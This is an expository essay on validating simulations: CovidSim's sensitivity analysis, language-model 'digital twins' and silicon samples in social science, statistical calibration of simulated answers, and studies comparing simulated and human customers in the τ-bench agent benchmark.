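In 2021, computational scientists in Amsterdam, London and Poznań published a study of how uncertainty in CovidSim's settings affects its predictions. They counted 940 settings, many of which, such as those for vaccination, played no part in simulating COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial team, they varied 60 of the settings in exploratory rounds and kept the 19 that appeared to matter for the final analysis.

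The team gave each of the 19 settings a range of equally likely values, based on data or expert opinion. They then ran CovidSim about 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, using a method that concentrated the runs on the most influential settings. Both scenarios combined school closures, isolation, household quarantine and general distancing. In the stricter one, R0 was 2.4, and school closures and distancing began when intensive care units admitted more than 60 new patients in a week and stopped when admissions fell below 15. In the looser one, R0 was 2.6 and the thresholds were 400 and 300.

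The team used a form of sensitivity analysis that calculates, for each setting, what fraction of the variance in predicted deaths came from varying that setting alone. Three settings accounted for about half of the variance in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one. One was the biological delay between catching the virus and becoming infectious, which mattered mainly at the beginning. The other two were the delay before case isolation starts and the amount of community contact that remains under social distancing. The geographic settings made little difference.

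The team measured uncertainty with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It averaged 0.195 across the 19 inputs. For predicted deaths, averaged over time, it was 0.61 in the stricter scenario and 0.39 in the looser one, so uncertainty grew by factors of about 3.1 and 2.0 from inputs to predictions.

Some growth in error is unavoidable when predicting an epidemic. Infections that double every 5 days multiply by 64 in 30 days, while those that double every 4.5 days multiply by about 102, so a 10 percent error in the doubling time becomes a 59 percent error in the number of infections. The factor of three also compares the combined effect of 19 uncertain inputs with the average uncertainty of one. Simply multiplying 19 independent inputs, each with a coefficient of variation of 0.195, would produce a factor of about five. The factor of three is a good reason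 to distrust a single predicted number, but it does not show that CovidSim was unusually fragile.

The spread of predictions is easier to interpret. *Report 9* predicted 8,700 deaths under the stricter scenario. The average across the new runs was almost twice that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many. The differences in Eglen's rerun were much smaller, at 5 percent.

Even these wide ranges did not capture Britain's recorded deaths well. The stricter scenario clearly predicted too few deaths. In both scenarios the epidemic took off too slowly, probably because the real one had started earlier than the Imperial team assumed. Britain did not follow either scenario exactly, so the comparison is an imperfect test of the model, but the researchers also tried thresholds estimated from British data and got similar results.

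Their ranges are probably too narrow as well, since they held R0 and the thresholds fixed within each scenario and did not change the model's structure. Varying a compliance rate between 60 and 80 percent never produces a population that starts at 80 percent and drops to 40 after two months, because the model doesn't include one.

### How other pandemic models were checked

CovidSim received far more scrutiny than most other Covid-19 models. *Agent-Based Social Simulation of the Covid-19 Pandemic* (Lorig, Johansson and Davidsson, 2021) reviewed 126 articles that had appeared by October 2020. In about three quarters of them, the modelers did not report whether or how anyone had validated the model. Some may have done checks they left out, but a government could not have known that from the articles.

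Of the remaining articles, 21 compared the simulation with real data, such as infections, hospital admissions or deaths. Four compared it with other models, which is weak evidence if those models haven't been validated either. Three used systematic testing, and two asked experts such as epidemiologists for their judgment.

The simulated people were usually simple. Most models assumed that everyone obeyed every restriction, so CovidSim's assumption of partial compliance was better than usual. Only six models had people who assessed their situation and chose what to do. Lorig and colleagues found the more sophisticated behavior mainly in models with fewer people, since simulating each decision takes computing time.

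Von Hoene and colleagues (2026), in *All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?*, reviewed 536 studies from 2020 to 2023 and found that the share reporting validation rose from 22 to 43 percent. Only 12 studies described a full program of verification, calibration, sensitivity analysis and validation. Among the 354 studies presented as useful for public policy, 41 percent reported validation, compared with 24 percent of the others.

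These figures count whether modelers reported a check, not whether the model passed it or whether the check suited the model's purpose.

### When new restrictions change behavior

Governments use such models to assess new policies, but the data describe how people behaved under the old rules. Robert Lucas warned that a model fitted to past behavior may not hold under new conditions. His warning applies especially to epidemics, because people can see the danger and react to it without a government order.

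In two imaginary populations, everyone normally meets 10 people a day and R0 is 2.4. In the obedient population, people cut their contacts to 4 a day when the government tells them to and go back to 10 when it lets them. In the fearful population, people ignore the government, cut their contacts to 4 when the hospitals are full, and meet more people again as the hospitals empty.

Suppose the government issues its order just as the hospitals fill up. Contacts fall from 10 to 4 in both populations, and each infected person infects about 0.96 others (2.4 × 4/10), so the epidemic slowly shrinks. A modeler with only this record can't tell the two populations apart, and will probably credit the order.

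The government then asks what would happen if it kept the order for three more months. The obedient population stays at 4 contacts and infections keep falling. The fearful population drifts back up to, say, 7 contacts as the hospitals empty. Each infected person then infects about 1.7 others, and the epidemic grows again even though the order is still in place. The populations would also have differed without an order, because fearful people would have cut their contacts anyway.

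If people act out of fear but the modeler assumes they act out of obedience, the model predicts too many deaths without an order and too few with one. Both errors exaggerate the order's effect. The model can also underestimate the effect, for instance if an order convinces people that the danger is real and they do more than it requires.

More data of the same kind may not help much. Ferguson and colleagues proposed switching restrictions on when intensive care admissions rose and off when they fell, so orders and fear would almost always coincide. Data from places where one occurred without the other, such as a region with a severe outbreak and no restrictions, would be more informative than another year of records from a country where they coincided.

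Ferguson and colleagues knew that behavior was uncertain. They considered it highly likely that people would change their behavior even without government measures, so they called the scenario with 510,000 deaths unlikely. They tried several values for R0, the fatality rate and the thresholds, but reported results for only one compliance rate per measure. The uncertainty study later found that assumptions about the measures mattered more than most other assumptions.

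The same mistake affected an influential American model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. According to Von Hoene and colleagues, the model assumed that everyone complied equally with social distancing, and its estimates were inaccurate but had narrow margins of error.

### Urgency and scenarios

Modelers can reasonably reply that the decision could not wait. *Report 9* appeared on 16 March and warned that an uncontrolled epidemic could fill Britain's critical care beds as early as the second week of April. With infections doubling every five days, a government that spent three weeks gathering better evidence would have faced about 18 times as many by the end. It would still have had to decide something, and without an unvalidated model it would often have had to rely on a guess that had not been validated either.

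Urgency justifies using a rough model, but it doesn't make the model's numbers more accurate. It also becomes a weaker explanation for missing validation as time passes. In Von Hoene and colleagues' review, publications peaked in the third quarter of 2021, and most of the studies from 2023 still reported no validation. Many of these modelers had more than three weeks to do their work, although publishing delays account for some of this and good data remained scarce.

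The other reply is that a scenario, unlike a forecast, estimates how many people would die if the government took certain measures and people responded in a certain way. Only 9 of the 536 studies were meant to forecast the epidemic under existing conditions, whereas 294 explored the effects of policies or health behavior. It would be unfair to call *Report 9* wrong just because half a million people did not die, since the country then restricted contact.

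A scenario can also be useful without being precise. Ferguson and colleagues found that even the best of the milder strategies would push demand for critical care beds to at least eight times capacity. Even if the model overestimated demand by a factor of two, demand would still be at least four times capacity.

But the defense has a limit, because comparing scenarios still means predicting each measure's effects. If a measure itself affects compliance, the modeler can't choose a compliance level independently of the measure. Errors in assumed compliance won't distort a ranking of measures only if they are similar for all of them, and they may differ because people may well tolerate a week of isolation better than five months of distancing.

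### Deciding whether a model is fit to use

Belfrage and colleagues (2024), in *[In]Credible Models*, propose that governments settle such questions through accreditation, a formal decision that a model is good enough for a particular use. They borrow the idea from the American military and describe how the US Coast Guard does it. Independent experts first list the tests the model must pass. The modelers then write a verification and validation plan that includes those tests, and record the results as they go. The experts can accredit all or part of the model. After the government has acted, both sides compare the prediction with the outcome.

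Belfrage and colleagues describe an imaginary case in which a city considers closing its schools. An epidemiologist, a sociologist and an expert in agent-based modeling assess a model of the closure. Its simulated people need company, and those who become too lonely may stop complying. Closing the schools slows the virus somewhat, but the benefit disappears if lonely children meet more often elsewhere. In CovidSim, people also met more in the community when schools closed, but the increase was fixed at 25 percent however long the closure lasted.

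Nobody has yet tried this accreditation scheme on a real decision, as Belfrage and colleagues acknowledge, and in March 2020 it would have had to work within days. Their sociologist could have questioned the compliance rates in that time, but probably could not have measured them. The comparison afterward is more feasible, and it can separate errors in the simulated virus from errors in the simulated people if someone records how many people complied. The modelers can put the real contact rates into the program and run it again. If the simulated deaths then match the real ones, the simulated virus was probably about right and the simulated people were wrong.

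## Language models in place of research participants

The Imperial team had to decide in advance how many simulated people would obey each restriction. A language model seems to remove the need for such guesses, because a researcher can describe a person and a situation to it and get a reaction within seconds. Some social scientists now use language models in place of survey respondents and experimental subjects. They can check their results more easily than the pandemic modelers could, because real people have often answered the same questions.

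### Answering as someone else

The simplest method starts from a demographic profile. The researcher writes, for example, "You are a 46-year-old woman from Ohio with a college degree who usually votes Republican", adds a survey question with its answer options, and asks the model which answer this woman would choose. A thousand such profiles in the right proportions make up a "silicon sample".

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital twin as a language model combined with rich information about one real person, so that its answers mimic that person's. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked about their life story and their views on social issues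 and improvised follow-up questions. The transcripts average about 6,500 words. To simulate a participant, the team put the transcript and up to four survey questions into the prompt and instructed the model to answer as that person.

The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

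The team removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, since these would have been easy for a twin to answer. Even so, the transcripts contain the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. When the team deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, the share of survey answers that the twins got right fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

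### What the 85 percent means

The study became known for the finding that the twins were 85 percent accurate on the General Social Survey. That sounds as if they got 85 of every 100 answers right, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that it is a normalized figure:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the twin gets right ÷ share of answers the person repeats two weeks later.

The division accounts for inconsistency in people's own answers. People change their minds, misread questions, or never had a firm opinion, so it would be unfair to expect a twin to predict answers that the person can't reproduce.

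Park and colleagues revised their paper in 2026, using the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, and now report the raw shares. These make it possible to put the normalized figure next to a null model, here the rule of giving every participant the most common answer:

| How the answers were produced | Answers right | Divided by people's own 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
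| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview plus other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A rule that uses no information about individuals scores 75 percent on the normalized scale, so a figure in the eighties is less impressive than it looks. The interviews close half the gap between that rule and people's own consistency, and interviews plus survey answers close two thirds, which is a real gain. The demographic profile closes about a twentieth, which should worry anyone who relies on silicon samples, since most such samples use demographic profiles.

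A twin can also predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Someone who says yes nine times out of ten, independently each time, will repeat her answer 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A twin that always says yes would be right 90 percent of the time, so it would score 110 percent when its accuracy is divided by her consistency.

Park and colleagues also trained a set of decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, on the participants' demographics and other survey answers. The trees got 72.6 percent right, practically the same as the best twins. But the trees had learned from other participants' answers to the question they were predicting. The twins did without those answers, so they have the advantage of being able to answer a question nobody has asked yet.

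The simulations did much worse at predicting people's choices in economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.27 to 0.29, depending on the information in the prompt. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Including a two-hour interview didn't make the predictions more accurate. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without capturing how they act when incentives change. This is a serious limitation for simulating customers, whose actions matter more than their opinions.

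Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior, and a fourth holds equity in it. A fifth co-founded another company in the field. The researchers collected the data and did the first analyses before either company existed, but they made the revisions after at least one had been founded.

### Twins in other tests

Toubia and colleagues (2025) built twins of 2,058 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. In behavioral economics experiments, the twins predicted people's responses 88 percent as accurately as the people repeated their own. This figure is also normalized.

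Toubia also co-wrote *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, which is much less encouraging. It reports five systematic distortions, including that twins lean toward stereotypes and make more rational choices than people do. Park and colleagues looked for the same problems in their own data. Simulations given only a demographic profile matched a simulation with no information about the person 75 percent of the time, but matched the actual person only 61 percent of the time. When the prompt included interviews and survey answers, they matched the no-information simulation 64 percent of the time and the actual person 73 percent of the time. Richer information therefore corrected the tendency to answer more like a generic respondent than like the individual, but not the excessive rationality in the economic games.

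Twins have done badly at estimating public opinion, which is a different purpose from predicting individuals. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center report, says that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

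*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports better results. It measures error as the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the simulated results to match the real ones. A model trained for this purpose had an error of 4.5 percent on questions withheld from its training, though they came from surveys similar to those it was trained on. A simple statistical model using demographics had an error of 5.1 percent, and using the national figure for every group gave an error of 5.6 percent, so the trained model improved on these baselines by about one percentage point or less.

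### Why simulated samples vary too little

Twins can predict individuals as accurately as the transcripts allow and still produce a bad poll. Suppose that 70 of 100 people with similar transcripts favor a policy, and nothing in the transcripts reveals which 70. The best guess for each person is "favor". Twins that make this guess are right 70 percent of the time, but the simulated poll shows 100 percent support.

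Each twin could instead answer at random, with a 70 percent chance of "favor". The poll would then be about right, but each twin would match the person it simulates only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A developer has to choose between predicting individuals' answers and reproducing the population's mix of opinions, and high accuracy on individuals is no evidence that the mix is right.

Park and colleagues found that simulated people's answers varied less than real participants' answers. The standard deviation was 70 percent of the real one when the prompts contained demographic profiles, and 87 percent when they contained interviews and survey answers. The simulated people were also too consistent in their politics. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among real participants, 0.57 with demographic profiles, and 0.38 with the richer prompts. The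 real sample contained many more people with unexpected combinations of views than the simulated ones did.

How much the range of opinion narrows depends on the language model, and newer models aren't always better. GPT-4o, which the team had used earlier, showed little of this narrowing with demographic profiles. The narrow range of opinion in a silicon sample can therefore be an artifact of the simulator that changes when the developer upgrades the model.

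### Simulated experiments

In an experiment, researchers assign people at random to different versions of a situation and compare the average responses. To simulate an experiment, they give the model each version and compare its answers. Even if the individual answers are poor, the difference between versions could still be accurate, because errors shared by both versions cancel out.

In the largest test of this kind, Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) used language models to simulate 156 randomly selected studies from psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. They also gave significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews this test along with other attempts to validate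 simulated participants.

Given the second figure, the first has little value. If a researcher simulates 200 possible effects, of which 100 exist, then at those rates 81 of the real effects and 83 of the absent ones will come out significant. After a significant result, the odds that an effect exists are still about even, so the simulation is no better than a null model that declares every proposed effect significant.

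That calculation is somewhat too harsh. Each figure is the highest among several language models, and the two may come from different models. Some effects that were not significant in people may also be real but too small for the original study to detect. Still, anyone who cites the 81 percent as a success rate should also cite the 83 percent. The share of reproduced effects also fell from 77 to 42 percent in studies on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

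In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate responses to 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples. The experiments included 476 effects and about 105,000 participants. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. The corresponding correlation in the study by Cui and colleagues was about 0.5.

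A simulator can achieve a high correlation by ranking effects correctly, even if it gets their sizes wrong. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and the simulator predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. In a commentary on the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026, Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4's estimates were also around twice as large as the real effects. He adds that GPT-4's forecasts combined with human ones were more accurate than either alone, which would make the model a useful second opinion.

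### Overestimated effects

Compressed variation is one reason for the exaggeration. Researchers often report an effect as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = difference between the two group averages ÷ standard deviation of the responses.

If the simulated responses vary too little, *d* is too large even when the difference between the groups is right, because the standard deviation is its denominator. But this explains only a small part of the exaggeration in Park and colleagues' five experiments. Simulations with demographic profiles overestimated *d* by a median factor of 8.2, and those with interviews and survey answers by 4.9. A standard deviation at 70 percent of the true one, as in the survey answers, would inflate *d* only by a factor of 1.4. Unless the simulated responses in the experiments varied far less than the survey answers did, the simulated groups must also have reacted much more strongly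 than real people.

Researchers who use an overestimate to plan a study will recruit too few participants, because the number they need is proportional to 1/*d*². To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2, they need about 400 people in each group. If a simulation puts the effect at 0.4, they will recruit only about 100 in each group, and their chance of detecting the true effect will drop below 30 percent.

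Simulations can also produce effects that don't occur in real participants. In one of the five experiments, real participants showed almost no effect (*d* = 0.04), but the demographic simulations showed a significant positive effect and the simulations with survey answers a significant negative one. The simulations with interviews correctly showed no significant effect, though one experiment is not enough to show that interviews prevent such mistakes.

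Some researchers would therefore use simulations only to decide which experiments to run with people. This demands much less of the simulations, because the conclusions still come from real participants. Hullman and colleagues still see a problem, since most effects in the behavioral sciences are small and simulators are worst at small effects. They cite four simulated experiments in which the model got the direction right for 10 of 12 relationships, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. A lab that picks the most promising of fifty simulated designs may mostly pick those whose simulated results have the largest errors.

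### Studies the model may have read

A language model might also reproduce an experiment's published results because its training text contained them. A model can recall that people in the original study punished unfair offers without being able to predict how people will react to an offer nobody has studied. Developers want simulated people for situations without data, so a test the model can pass from memory doesn't show whether the simulation is fit for that use.

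The cleanest check for memorization is to test a model on studies that can't have been in its training data. Hewitt and colleagues did this with experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation was 0.90, slightly higher than for the whole collection, so memorization can't account for their main result. Such checks are rare. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 comparisons between language models and people, in which only Hewitt and colleagues tested a model on new scenarios against human forecasters.

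Memorization could have affected some results in Park and colleagues' study but not others. The interviews are not public, so no model could have learned from them what a particular participant thinks. But the five experiments come from papers published between 2015 and 2017, and the results of an attempt to repeat them appeared in 2025, well before Claude Opus 5.5. Memorization may therefore account for some of the 0.92 correlation between the simulated effects and the real ones.

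Another solution is to define the whole family of situations in advance, for example every version of an economic game with two to ten players and a stake of 1 to 100 dollars. Researchers then test the simulator on a random sample from that family. Even if the model has memorized some versions, they make up about the same share of the sample as of the family, so the measured accuracy is a fair estimate for the whole family, though not for any other game.

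### Simulated societies and model judges

Some researchers go further and let many language models interact, as in an agent-based model. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 of these simulated societies. It is the published version of the review cited in an earlier section, which found that 15 of the studies used only subjective checks. Seven more relied mainly on subjective judgment, so 22 of the 35 depended on it mainly or entirely. One person classified the studies, so a few might belong in a different category, but the overall pattern is clear.

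Modelers often checked a simulation's realism just by noticing a familiar social pattern, such as simulated users forming echo chambers, conforming to the majority, or staying at home during a simulated epidemic. In Axelrod's model of culture, such a pattern at least had to come from the rules. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about echo chambers and may simply be reproducing it. Larooij and Törnberg call this data leakage, and it makes reproducing well-known findings an especially weak test.

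Checks also tended not to test whether the model suited its purpose. If a simulation is meant to show how a recommendation algorithm affects a social network, the modelers should check whether simulated users share posts and form ties as real users do. It matters little whether the posts sound human. One of the few teams to make such a comparison studied the "herd effect" on Reddit, where early likes or dislikes influence later ones. The simulated users followed the herd more strongly than people did, a difference that reading their posts would not have revealed.

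An increasingly common shortcut is to have a language model judge whether the simulated people are realistic. But the judge and the simulator learned from much the same text, so they are likely to have the same misconceptions. For example, suppose real customers mostly write things like "wheres my refund", while the simulator writes polite paragraphs. If the judge has also learned to expect polite paragraphs, it will rate the simulator highly and may rate the real messages as less realistic. A high score then shows only that the two models agree. The problem is worse when the judge and the simulator are built from the same model, because language models tend to favor their own output.

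In some studies, model judges agree with human raters, which could support the practice. Larooij and Törnberg reply that this agreement may instead reflect how poor human raters are at telling generated text from human text. Either way, the judge itself needs validation. A modeler could test how often it correctly tells real conversations from simulated ones, but this requires real conversations, and it is usually better to compare those with the simulated ones directly.

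### Two ways to use simulated answers

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of drawing conclusions from simulated participants. Most researchers treat simulated participants as interchangeable with people, showing that the simulator matches human data on some questions and then using it on related questions without further correction. Statistical calibration instead assumes that the simulator is wrong and uses a smaller human sample to estimate by how much.

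Even when their average error is low, simulated answers are interchangeable with human ones only if their errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing. Suppose Democrats and Republicans both donate 50 dollars on average. A simulator that puts Democrats at 52 dollars and Republicans at 48 gets the overall average exactly right but invents a four-dollar difference between the parties. A researcher can't rule out this kind of error without human data on the same question. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's answers were 90 percent accurate, yet the 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

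For an average, the simplest version of statistical calibration is

corrected average = simulated average + average of (human answer − simulated answer) on the shared cases.

The shared cases are people for whom the researcher has both a real answer and a simulated one. Say she wants to know what share of adults support a policy. She simulates 10,000 people, and 62 percent of them support it. She also asks 500 real people and simulates the same 500. Of these, 60 percent support the policy in the simulation, but only 51 percent do in reality. The simulator is 9 percentage points too high on the shared cases, so the corrected estimate is

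62 + (51 − 60) = 53 percent.

The corrected estimate differs slightly from the 51 percent in the human sample because the simulator predicted slightly less support among the 500 people than among the 10,000. This suggests that the 500 happened to be slightly less supportive than the population, and the correction adjusts for that.

The method works even if the simulator is badly biased, as long as several conditions hold. The 500 people and the 10,000 profiles must come from the same population, or the researcher must know how to reweight them. If the 500 are college students and the profiles represent all adults, the 9 points are the simulator's error for students. The researcher must use the same model and prompt for both groups. The model must also not have learned from the 500 people's answers, or its errors on them will be unusually small. Finally, the researcher needs enough shared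 cases to estimate the error well. If only 60 of the 500 belong to a minority group, the estimate for that group has a margin of error of roughly 13 points before any correction, and the simulator can't reduce it by much unless it predicts that group's answers well.

Calibration can even make an estimate worse. The 500 human answers alone have a margin of error of about 4.4 points. If the simulator gives the wrong answer for 20 percent of the shared cases, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 4.0 points. If it is wrong for 40 percent of them, the margin rises to about 5.6, and the researcher would have done better to ignore the 10,000 simulated people. A more flexible version of the formula, called prediction-powered inference, avoids this by giving the simulation a weight λ:

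corrected average = human average − λ × (simulated average on the shared cases − simulated average on the large sample).

In the example, the estimate is 51 − λ × (60 − 62), or 51 + 2λ. Setting λ = 1 gives 53 percent as before, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the simulation. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a useless simulator gets a weight near zero and does little harm.

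So far, the gains have been small. In one study, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The result was as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 percent. In two large social surveys with 100 human responses, the gain was at most 14 percent. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human answers to estimate the simulator's error might be just as satisfied using only those answers. For cheap surveys, they probably would be. When participants are expensive, as in some health studies, recruiting an eighth fewer may justify the extra work.

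A correction also applies only to the situation where the researcher measured it. If the percentages in the example were success rates of a refund assistant, the shop could report 53 percent with some confidence, but the 9-point correction would no longer hold once the shop trained the assistant against the simulator. The shop would need new conversations with real customers to measure the correction again after every substantial change, and reinforcement learning changes the assistant many times.

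## Simulated customers in an agent benchmark

τ-bench (τ is the Greek letter tau) tests AI agents much like the refund assistant in the earlier examples. A language model plays a customer who needs help from a shop or an airline, and the agent can take actions through software as well as write messages. The company Sierra released τ-bench in 2024, and AI developers now commonly use it to compare agents. In 2026, two research teams published studies in which people played the customer instead.

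### How a task works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary shop with 115 tasks and an imaginary airline with 50. The shop's database contains 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders.

Each task starts with an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the language model GPT-4 has to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. According to the instruction, she is in debt, sad and very brief. Before each of Mei's messages, GPT-4 receives this instruction and the conversation so far, but not the records the agent has looked up.

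The agent has a document with the shop's rules and 15 tools, which are small programs that read or change the shop's database. One rule allows a single return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to tell Mei that she must choose. Returning the bottle saves her $54.04 and the exchanges save her $41.64, so she should choose the return.

When GPT-4 writes a stop marker, the conversation ends and a program computes the agent's reward:

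reward = (1 if the database matches the answer key, otherwise 0) × (1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, otherwise 0).

Mei's agent passes if it files the return of the bottle with a refund to her credit card, changes nothing else, and mentions both amounts. This check is fast and needs no human judge, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss mistakes. For example, an agent that files the return without asking Mei to confirm it breaks the shop's rules but still passes.

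The check works only if each instruction leads to exactly one correct outcome. If an instruction left the payment method open, for example, the customer might choose a different one each time. Yao and colleagues therefore tested each instruction, removed ambiguities and tested it again. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks with few or no successes. A language model played the customer in all of these trials.

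### What the designers checked

Yao and colleagues also checked the simulated customer for mistakes. They tried four ways of prompting it, read 50 failed airline conversations for each, and blamed the customer for at most 4 percent of the failures.

A later audit was less favorable. *τ²-Bench* (2025), which introduced a successor to the benchmark, had two people review each conversation against the customer's instructions. Customers made mistakes in 40 percent of retail conversations and 47 percent of airline conversations. Mistakes made the task impossible to complete in 12 percent of all retail conversations and 13 percent of all airline conversations. The same agent failed 44 percent of airline tasks, so mistakes of this kind could explain up to 30 percent of its airline failures. The two audits used different models and reviewers, which may account for some of the difference from the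 earlier audit's 4 percent. Customers made fewer mistakes in a new telecom setting, where they operated a simulated phone and the software determined what they saw on it. They made mistakes in 16 percent of those conversations, including 6 percent where the mistake made the task impossible.

Both audits checked whether the simulated customer followed its instructions. It can follow them perfectly and still be much easier to serve than a person, and only a comparison with people can reveal that.

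### Changing only the customer

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the model that played the customer. On the 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer to 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran each combination three times, and the standard deviation between runs was at most 3.5 points, so chance probably doesn't explain a gap of nearly nine points. The agent may have done better with the newer model partly because that model's training data included τ-bench tasks.

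The gap is large compared with the differences that developers use the benchmark to measure. In Yao and colleagues' original results, the two best agents on retail tasks were 3.5 points apart. A developer who upgrades the simulated customer between two tests could easily mistake the resulting change in score for an improvement in the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each participant played the customer in four tasks, following nearly the same instructions as a simulated customer. The team removed names and personality traits from both sets of instructions. GPT-4o was again the agent.

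The study used 18 retail tasks, chosen to vary in difficulty. The team first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked three tasks where the agent had never succeeded, three where it had succeeded once, and so on up to three where it had succeeded every time. The agent's success rate with simulated customers was therefore exactly 50 percent across the 18 tasks. With American participants as customers, it was 45.2 percent.

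### When the averages agree and the details don't

A difference of five points looks tolerable, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks:

| Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with people | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Hard | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| All | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

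To capture such errors, Seshadri and colleagues used a measure called expected calibration error, which they adapted from work on how far to trust a model's stated confidence. (It measures a mismatch and does not adjust anything, unlike the kinds of calibration in earlier sections.) If *h<sub>i</sub>* is the success rate with people at difficulty level *i*, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the rate with simulated customers, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of human conversations at that level, then

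calibration error = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* |*h<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>*|.

In the example, the weighted average error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points. For the American participants, it was 15.1 points. The largest errors were on two groups of tasks. On the three hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people. On the tasks where it succeeded 60 percent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0 percent of the time with people.

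Some of this error comes from how the team sorted the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 30 percent will still fail five times in a row about one time in six (0.7<sup>5</sup>). If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, tasks with no successes in five runs have an average true rate of one in seven, or 14 percent, and tasks with five successes have an average of 86 percent. Even people who behaved exactly like the simulator would then produce a calibration error of about 9 points. The 15.1 should therefore be compared with a figure well above zero, though that figure would be lower than 9 if most tasks were either very easy or very hard.

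The two largest errors remain after this correction. On the hardest tasks, the corrected figures are 14 percent with simulated customers and 31 percent with people. At the 60 percent level, they are 57 percent and 39 percent. But each level contains only three tasks, so one odd task could account for much of either difference. A fresh set of simulated runs on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the error is real, at very little cost.

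### Whose customers the simulator resembles

The American participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The team recruited three age groups in the United States but only people aged 18 to 34 elsewhere.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
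| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average of 50 percent is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English, even though the calibration error for this group is 11.7 points. The same average is nearly 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a shop that trusted it would not notice that its agent serves these customers worse.

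The sorting problem affects both groups equally, so it can't explain the difference between 11.7 and 20.3. After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues still found that the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was widest among people over 55, with success rates of 52.1 and 33.4 percent, but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Because the two groups differed in race as well as dialect, the study can't establish whether the agent misunderstood the dialect or something else made the conversations harder. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

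Seshadri and colleagues tried to fix the simulator by changing its instructions. Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39 percent of their messages, compared with 20 percent for people, so the team instructed the simulator to be less polite. This reduced the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points but increased it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4 points. Giving the simulator a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants.

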